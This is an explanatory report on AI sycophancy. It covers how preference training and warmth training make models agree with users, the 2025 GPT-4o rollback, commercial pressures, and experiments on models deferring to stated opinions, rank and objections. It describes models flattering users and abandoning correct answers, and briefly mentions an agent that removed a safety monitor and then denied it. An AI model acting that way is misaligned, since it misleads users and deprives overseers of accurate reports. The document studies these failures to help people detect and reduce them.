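Strong training can turn even a weak preference into a strong habit, and the 59% preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues call weak is almost the figure in the minister example. The datasets conflict on the more telling question of whether raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. High stakes doubled the overall gap in Chatbot Arena but cut it by three quarters in HH-RLHF. The results seem to depend heavily on who does the rating and what instructions they are given.

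Developers also use AI models as raters, which can introduce another bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for models trained on rubrics favouring the opposite values. That difference is modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

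### Agreeableness from other parts of training

Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile Perez's result with the case against RLHF. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to release, and found two behaviours with different origins. Base models already shifted towards a claim that appeared in the question. They largely did not give up an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did, often from supervised fine-tuning onwards. In one model family, preference training reduced this tendency. The models were small and gave one-letter answers without reasoning, so the finding may not apply to the systems leaders use.

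Preference training can also pass on sycophancy when nobody has rewarded a flattering answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model trained with direct preference optimisation. This method skips the separate reward model and rearranges the earlier formula so that the reward is beta × ln(new probability / old probability). After this training, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%.

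OLMo 3's training data contained no overt examples of caving in. For about half of the data, the developers had taken the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to cave in. OLMo 3 apparently picked up this tendency from thousands of innocuous answers, since it caved in only 0.6% of the time when trained with the preferred and rejected labels swapped.

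### Training for warmth

Companies also train models to be friendly, regardless of how raters judge accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect on five models, including GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts, then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies. This raised the models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

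| What the user's message added | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |

These increases are large, since the original models had error rates of 4 to 35%, depending on the task. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages.) Telling the warm models about the stakes did not narrow the gap, which suggests that a chatbot may not become more careful when the matter is grave. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

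Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original to 13 lower, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning without human ratings, so it is evidence about warmth rather than RLHF. But RLHF could easily make models warmer too if raters like warm answers.

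### When agreement is the right answer

An adviser to a minister who is usually right should agree with the minister most of the time, so counting agreeable answers would make a good adviser look like a flatterer. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user gives some cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer a worse guide to the truth. By this definition, neither kindness alone nor changing an answer in response to new evidence is sycophantic.

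The data support this objection. For valid factual claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found gaps of about 14 points in favour of the more agreeable answer in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in those cases the raters were right to reward it. The base models' deference to claims in the question can also be sensible, since they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the tests they reviewed had people judge whether the answers came across as sycophantic.

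But even if raters have good judgement, the model may not. If raters always pick the true answer and users are right 60% of the time, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that can recognise agreement but not truth would then learn the same 0.405 gap as before, and when users are wrong, the assistant would end up agreeing with them 88% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real reward models can recognise some truths. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same worry, that models may learn a broad link between agreement and reward from data full of valid claims.

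A model's "yes" is useful to a leader to the extent that the model is more likely to say it when it is correct than when it is wrong. Giving in to objections that come without evidence or argument lowers this likelihood ratio. Several of the trained models that Yao and colleagues tested dropped their most confident answers about as readily as their least confident ones when a user objected and named another option.

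### Training remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the minister example, that penalty is 0.405, which cancels the raters' bias toward agreement and returns the model to agreeing half the time. It doesn't reduce agreement further because it removes only what RLHF added. To apply the penalty, developers need to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement expressed through emphasis or omission. A model trained hard against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not measured how much of RLHF's other benefit the penalty preserves.

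Making a reward model better at recognizing truthful answers reduces sycophancy, but only up to a point. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. They also had a deliberately flattering model write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. When they used the ordinary reward model to choose among these answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Choosing with perfect knowledge of which answers were truthful would still have produced a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, presumably because some batches contained no truthful answer.

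Developers can also change who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward those that share their misconceptions, and that separate raters would do so less. The datasets above don't settle this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a wider range of raters and checking whether the data reward agreement where users are wrong. Both measures take time and money. Removing suspect examples may achieve little, since Blank and colleagues found that filtering out up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect. Swapping the labels worked far better, but it would also teach the model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

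Two newer proposals have weaker evidence behind them. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. It proves that, with enough sampled answers and under certain assumptions, honest answers score higher on average than sycophantic ones, but it doesn't prove that training will converge on honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training example with how much its evaluator rewards agreement, then runs the model with a label for an evaluator who can't be flattered. The method did best under that label, which never appeared in training, but the test used addition problems.

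Training a model to stand its ground also makes it harder to correct. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models hold their answers more firmly, both when users made bad suggestions and when users tried to correct real mistakes. A leader who knows something the model does not would then struggle to put it right. Changing the wording of a question can help without any retraining, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic the answer is.

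Models given the cold style in the warmth study lost little or no accuracy, but they lacked the friendly manner that many companies want to sell. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. It is still unknown whether either method would preserve both qualities.

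## The GPT-4o rollback and the commercial pull towards agreement

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering people. The company published two accounts of the mistake, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its current and former staff. These sources explain in some detail how OpenAI came to release a model that broke the company's rules.

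### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, within days. The company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but it relied too heavily on short-term feedback, and the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

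A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users may also give one after hearing that a weak plan is brilliant. Users are also rating answers to their own questions, a practice Shapira and colleagues distrust.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal to see what would change. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, as giving another partial cause. He said the update had launched with a system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that had unintended effects. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that staff who examined the update also blamed training that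 had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions, such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
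| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | No test tracked sycophancy |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions, and the one staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it.

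OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the reporters that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than a feeling that something was off.

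The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured approval. People who enjoy flattery approve of it, so flattery looked like an improvement, and testing more users would only have made this misleading result look more certain. OpenAI needed to test the model with questions on which a good adviser would disagree with the user. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses the April update as an example of how far a model can depart from such a document.

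### A partial rollback

Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law lists more serious reports, including praise for a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the system message late on Sunday and on Monday started the full rollback, which took about a day.

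OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a model that Altman thought too flattering. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding.

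OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good, and to announce even subtle changes. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI has since published some evidence of following through. The GPT-5 system card, a safety document released with the model in August 2025, included sycophancy results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality would become more conversational. The promise to block a launch is harder for outsiders to check, because it matters most when users like a model that the company's testers distrust.

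### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and was less validating. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. A petition to keep it drew more than 20,000 signatures, as National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026).

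OpenAI (2026) wrote in its retirement notice that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, while other outlets said 800,000. The percentage probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose it.

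These protests are weak evidence that people want flattery. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first protest and found that over a fifth of users called GPT-4o a companion, which suggests attachment more than a taste for praise. OpenAI reports that subscribers missed the model's warmth and its help with creative work, and wrote that this feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth can bring sycophancy.

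Other evidence on what users want is mixed. HH won its A/B test, yet ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people rated flattering answers more highly, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in most of their data. People may well enjoy moderate agreement and object only when it becomes absurd. That would be bad for leaders, because they are less likely to notice moderate agreement.

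Organisations can also keep using a model after the public loses access to it. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An official who reads that a company has replaced a flattering model should therefore check which model their office's tool uses.

### What the Model Spec now requires

Under the Model Spec in force at the time of the April update, the model was supposed to behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", and to keep the facts in its answers the same however a question was phrased. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the rule against sycophancy ranked above the advice to express uncertainty, which was only a guideline, meaning a weak default that context can override. The Spec therefore protected users better against flattery than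 against overconfidence.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The value of honesty and transparency requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes objectivity as a strong default when the model answers questions. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not take that side merely because the user seems to want it to. A chief executive who asks whether to divest should therefore get an impartial answer, but would still get a one-sided one by typing "explain why divestment is correct".

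The new text also addresses the cause of the 2025 failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage critical of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". According to the passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences, without overriding the user's decision.

The Spec lets developers who build a product on the model tell it to take a particular perspective. A ministry could therefore give its internal tool the government's point of view, and an official who used the tool might not know. The Spec also calls for the model to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. A leader who leaves an opinion out of a question may already have revealed it in an earlier conversation.

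A rule also depends on training to make the model follow it, and the 2025 update broke an existing rule. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rulebook. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Whether newer models flatter more

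AI companies have reported both falls and rises in sycophancy. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported sycophancy in about 5% of GPT-5's answers on a test where GPT-4o had scored 14.5%. But xAI, Musk's AI company, reported a rise on its own test, from 7% for Grok 4 to about 20% for Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025 and promoted partly for its personality. Trump's reported session with Grok took place the following month, though it is unclear which version he used. Each company chooses its own test, so the figures can show a trend within one company but cannot be used to rank the companies.

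Anthropic has also studied how people use its models. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions. A model can therefore have a low average rate of sycophancy and still flatter users often on particular subjects. Flattery could also be common on questions about strategy, where users have strong convictions and answers are hard to check.

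Outside researchers have also found improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the campaign group Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. But that is a different problem, and the finding is little evidence of whether GPT-5 would contradict a minister.

### What pays

By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for its managers, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

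OpenAI's defence is that people return to a product because it is useful, which is often true. A programmer whose code keeps failing will try another chatbot, so companies that want to keep customers have a reason to make their chatbots accurate when users can quickly check the answers. But a pleasing answer may keep customers just as well if they can't check it quickly, and advice on a reform or a military campaign is mostly of this kind.

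In *AI Sycophancy: Impacts, Harms & Questions*, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine (2025) ask whether companies have measured how flattery affects growth and paid subscriptions, and whether executives' pay depends on such numbers. The HH test partly answers the first question, since users returned to HH more often. But the versions differed in other ways, so flattery may not have been the reason.

Some commercial pressures, including bad publicity and lawsuits, favour accuracy. Bad publicity made OpenAI reverse the April update within days, although subtler flattery would have drawn less attention. By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death cases. After the first prominent suit that year, over a teenager's suicide, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A government harmed by bad advice would find it much harder to win a lawsuit, because it would have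 to show that the chatbot, not its own ministers, caused the decision.

Business customers should also care about an AI system's accuracy, since they bear the consequences of its mistakes. They can best resist flattery when the buyer is not the person the system flatters. A bank's purchasing department, for example, can compare error rates without caring whether traders enjoy the conversation. That protection disappears when a chief executive chooses their own AI adviser after a few agreeable sessions with it.

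### When the customer is a government

A defence ministry has some advantages over an ordinary user. It can test a system before buying it, and a large contract does not depend on how one officer feels about it. OpenAI does not by default train its models on business customers' data, so a general's approval would not influence training the way a consumer's thumbs-up can. But consumer ratings have already helped to shape the model the ministry buys.

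A government customer has one great disadvantage, which is that it cannot easily learn from results. To distinguish reliably between an adviser that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time, it would need the outcomes of roughly 300 decisions from each. Few ministries face that many comparable decisions, and secrecy limits what they can share with the supplier. They are therefore likely to judge the system by whether senior users like it. A head of government is an extreme case, because a supplier that displeases that one person could lose its contract or face new regulation. Selling to governments therefore probably weakens the pull towards agreement when a testing office chooses the system, and strengthens it when the leader does.

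US procurement rules address accuracy. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In guidance that December, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for purchases.

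On paper, these terms cover overconfidence fairly well but flattery only indirectly. They also carry a risk, because the order requires ideological neutrality and the administration that uses the model also judges whether it is neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. A supplier unsure how officials will judge neutrality has reason to learn what they believe, much like the subordinate in Prendergast's model.

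A contract could require a more direct test for flattery. The buyer would put each question to the model twice, saying once that the minister favours the plan and once that the minister opposes it, and count how often the recommendation changes. Repeating each version several times would separate flattery from random variation. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so a ministry could run the test on the questions it faces, including secret ones.

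## When models give way to rank, expertise and firm opinions

A leader can sway a chatbot's answer by stating an opinion ("I think the blockade will work"), claiming expertise or rank ("as a former admiral"), or challenging an answer it has already given ("are you sure?"). Researchers test each of these cues by adding it to a question and counting how often the answer changes. But a change isn't always a fault, because some opinions deserve attention.

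### How far an opinion should move an answer

Suppose a model gives a plan a 30% chance of success, which is odds of 3 to 7. An expert who is right two times in three then endorses the plan. That endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds double to 6 to 7, or about 46%. The endorsement would need a likelihood ratio above 9 to justify an estimate of 80%.

| Who endorses the plan | Likelihood ratio | Estimate it justifies |
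|---|---|---|
| Someone who endorses every plan | 1 | 30% |
| An expert who is right two times in three | 2 | 46% |
| An expert who is right 80% of the time | 4 | 63% |
| An expert who is right about 90% of the time | 9.3 | 80% |

By this standard, rank matters only if it comes with better judgement of the question at hand. A model that has moved its estimate to 46% should keep it there when the leader repeats the point more firmly, and move it further only for a new fact or argument.

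Even when a model defers to a leader's opinion by the right amount, its answer can mislead a leader who takes it for an independent view. If the endorsement was the leader's own, the 46% already includes it, and a leader who counts it again will reach 63%. A careful adviser would give both figures, 30% without the leader's opinion and 46% with it.

Most of the experiments below are cruder than this. They use questions with known answers and a user who is wrong, so they show that a model changed its answer but seldom whether the change was larger than the cue justified.

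### A stated opinion

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed a wrong answer, which had been picked at random. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. All seven are far weaker than the chatbots leaders use, so the exact rates may not apply to those chatbots.

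The way a user phrases an opinion makes a large difference to how much it sways a model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 21 phrasings on 14 newer open models, using about 42,000 factual questions. A user who was "not very sure" had the least influence. The most influential phrasing presented a wrong opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next most influential credited the opinion to an unnamed expert and cut accuracy by 16 points.

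The result for "we" should worry ministries, which often use the word in their papers, though it probably overstates the problem. A literal answer to "what do we think?" is whatever the group has just said it thinks. Seo and colleagues also found that the stakes had little effect on the models' accuracy, which varied by at most 4 points between users who were merely curious and users who needed the answer for a very important project.

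### Where the opinion takes over inside the network

A language model passes a question through a stack of layers. The Llama model that Wang and colleagues examined most closely has 32. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts the model's state after each layer into the answer it would give if it stopped there.

No answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. After that, the correct answer took the lead when the user had given no opinion. When the user had given a wrong opinion, the user's answer began to gain at around layer 16 and dominated from about layer 19. The correct answer never had a strong lead before this, so the model seems not to have fully worked it out, rather than to have worked it out and hidden it.

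Wang and colleagues also copied the model's internal state from a run in which the user gave no opinion into a run in which the user gave one. Agreement with the user fell by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it. This is limited evidence for the mechanism because they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, where replacing the state comes close to replacing the answer.

### Do the most senior users get the most deference?

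Wang and colleagues tested whether models defer more to users who claim expertise by having users describe themselves as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. They report that this changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model, although their full results include a 7-point gap for one model, Pythia. The other six models agreed slightly more with the self-described beginner than with the expert.

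They also presented the same opinions as someone else's. The table averages their results over the seven models.

| Who holds the wrong opinion | Agreement with "I believe" | Agreement with "they believe" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 63% | 43% |
| Intermediate | 61% | 46% |
| Expert | 62% | 48% |

Agreement was lower when the opinion belonged to a third person, but that person's standing then had a larger effect. In the Llama model, agreement rose from 24% when the person was a beginner to 35% when the person was an expert.

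This may explain why *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that models deferred much more to sources of higher rank. The study gave three small models questions from the US medical licensing exam, each followed by a wrong hint from a third party. A first-year medical student's hint had almost no effect. The same hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model, and for the two ranks in between, the effect grew with rank. Reasoning step by step did not reliably help. In one case a model worked out the correct physiology and then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted it.

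This experiment is closer to an aide typing "the minister, a former surgeon, believes", while the one that found little effect is closer to a minister typing "I believe". Seo and colleagues' larger test also found little effect when users described themselves. Accuracy differed by at most 2 points between users who claimed expertise and those who said they had none, and a user who warned "I will be evaluating your response" had no more influence than one who said they trusted AI.

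Tests on commercial models had similar results. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared how models responded to a wrong answer from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and to the same answer in a note crediting it to "the verified source". The note led seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to abandon 45 to 88% of their correct trivia answers. Most of these seven gave way less to the user. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both.

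Some of that deference is reasonable, since a source that someone has really verified should count as strong evidence, and the open models that Kumar and Chopra tested with several wordings gave less weight to hedged sources. But anyone can type the word "verified". Kumar and Chopra also found that deference to sources and deference to users are partly separate inside the network. In one model, suppressing the internal signal for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points but agreement with a wrong user by only 17. A developer could therefore train a model to disagree with a president who is wrong and still leave it too trusting of the president's briefing papers.

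The order of the text also affects deference, even though it carries no evidence. Moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it raised deference in five small models by up to 9.9 points, according to *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026).

None of these experiments had a user claim to be a prime minister or a general. The closest test of organisational rank is *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which paired two copies of the same small model. Calling one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee" produced a 35-point gap in how often each deferred to the other. But no human took part in these conversations, and the effect disappeared when the senior title went to the weaker of two different models.

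Little evidence supports the claim that users who call themselves experts get the most deferential answers, and the claim about high office remains untested. Leaders may still get more deference than other people because many of them state their opinions with great confidence.

### Objections after the answer

Leaders can also object to a model's answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases. They switched to the right answer in 43.52% of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%. Once a model had given way, it usually kept giving way when challenged again.

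Three quarters of the changes were therefore improvements, but the script always opposed the model's first answer, so it challenged every wrong one. A leader who objects only to unwelcome answers will be right much less often. Bare disagreement produced the most corrections, while objections with invented citations most often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in one of the conclusions of *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues). *SycEval* had reported that, on maths questions, models gave way more often to objections made before their answer than to objections made after it. However, all the early objections named a rival answer, and some of the later ones did not. When Gupta and colleagues tested the two factors separately in three small open models, naming a rival answer raised the rate of giving way by 14 to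 49.5 percentage points. When they compared early and late objections that were alike in whether they named a rival answer, models gave way less often to the early ones in three of five tests.

Much of an objection's effect thus comes from the opinion it states. For a leader who wants a model to check its answer, "are you sure?" is safer than "I think it's the other one", though even the bare question can do harm, since Claude 1.3 often apologised for correct answers when asked it. The exact rates are somewhat unreliable, because moving an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question made one model that Gupta and colleagues tested give way 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often.

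Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models are also more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it comes as a follow-up than when they see both arguments side by side. Stronger models resist pressure better. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), which tested models under pressure over several rounds, sycophancy was up to 81.4% lower in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family.

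### Flawed instructions from managers

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on 30 business scenarios, which are closer to an executive's work than quiz questions are. Ten scenarios were strategic, ten tactical and ten operational. Each contained three ambiguities, such as an undefined goal or a clash between a company's policy and an investor's demand. The models tried to identify these ambiguities, and management experts then answered the clarifying questions from the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

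Gemini made recommendations from instructions with all three ambiguities, with one, and with none. Resolving the ambiguities raised its score for respecting the stated constraints from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, as judged by Claude. But the advice scored about equally well on whether a manager could act on it with or without the ambiguities, so a practical-sounding plan didn't show that the instructions were clear.

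The researchers then inserted one flawed premise into each of three scenarios and recorded whether the models challenged it. In a weak challenge, the model noted the problem but complied anyway.

| Premise | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product for global loneliness achieves "broad market adoption" with 100 users in its first month | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
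| Half of bottle customers must switch to tubes while bottle sales stay at 100% | Weak challenge | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| The company must invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

Most of the models refused to lie for a manager, but three of the four accepted an absurd target and planned for it. Leaders are probably more likely to set a bad target than to order fraud, so the target result in the first row may matter most.

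The evidence is thin, because each conclusion rests on a single scenario. The second premise also isn't strictly impossible, since the company could find new bottle customers. It is hard to tell deference from carelessness, because there was no version in which the premise came from someone other than the manager. But an inability to notice problems doesn't seem to fully explain DeepSeek's results, since it found about 95% of the contradictions in the first part of the study, when its task was to look for ambiguities. A manager might therefore benefit from asking for a list of problems with the instructions before asking for a plan.

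Newer models differ in a similar way. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used AI graders to compare models' advice on personal and work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored moderate to high. The models were less flattering about work conflicts than personal ones, which is mildly encouraging for executives.

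### Asking instead of telling

If stating an opinion causes much of the sycophancy, an obvious remedy is to leave the opinion out. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements, such as "I believe that…" or "I am convinced that…". Two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

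The models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions. Their answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. The models were more sycophantic when users expressed a belief than when they made a plain statement, and slightly more sycophantic still when users expressed a conviction. But the median score was only 1, so at least half of the answers were barely sycophantic.

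Part of the gap may come from the scoring method. The graders looked for things like excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model's verdict changed.

The study also compared several remedies for sycophancy in replies to messages that state an opinion. The table shows the factor by which each remedy reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score, converted from the study's estimates.

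| Remedy | Reduction in the odds |
|---|---|
| The model first rewrites "I believe" as "the user believes" | 1.3 times |
| An instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 1.9 times |
| The model first rewrites the message as a question | 2.6 times |
| A second model rewrites it and passes on only the question | 5.4 times |

The last method probably works best because the answering model never sees the opinion. The first row comes from a separate test on first-person messages, where the plain instruction again did better than changing the pronoun. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers build the rewriting step into their products, but cautions that the study covered single messages on matters without a clear right answer.

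Another method has the model consider both possibilities before it answers. In *SWAY* (2026), this brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, including some where a direct instruction had failed or backfired. One model, Claude Haiku, overcorrected and began to lean against the user's view.

### What a leader's office can do

The simplest precaution is for the leader's office to ask the model for a probability before giving the leader's view, then add the view and the reasons for it and ask again. The difference between the two answers shows how much weight the model gave the leader. If the estimate rises from 30% to 46%, the model has treated the leader as an expert who is right two times in three. If it rises to 80%, the model has treated the leader as right nine times in ten, and the office can judge whether the reasons justify that much weight.

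Based on Kim and Khashabi's finding, an aide can challenge an answer by opening a new conversation and presenting both arguments without saying whose they are. Aides should give the model intelligence reports with their original caveats, and should leave out labels such as "verified" unless they also give the grounds for those labels.

These measures fail when the question itself reveals the preferred answer. The question "How can we make the blockade work by March?" assumes there will be a blockade. A rewriting model can change it to "Will a blockade work by March?", but it can't detect that the staff never asked about negotiations. The attached documents may all come from the blockade's supporters, and a chatbot's memory may already contain the leader's view. Removing every such clue would also take out facts the model needs, including things the leader really does know better.

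Staff can also undo the benefit of neutral wording by asking repeatedly and reporting only the answer they want. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an aide who wants a "yes" asks it five times with slightly different wording. If the answers vary independently, a bad plan will get at least one "yes" 67% of the time, and a good plan almost always will. A "yes" that reaches the leader this way is about 1.5 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, instead of 4 times as likely with a single question. That is the same as if the model had echoed the leader half the time. The leader can avoid this only by seeing all five answers.

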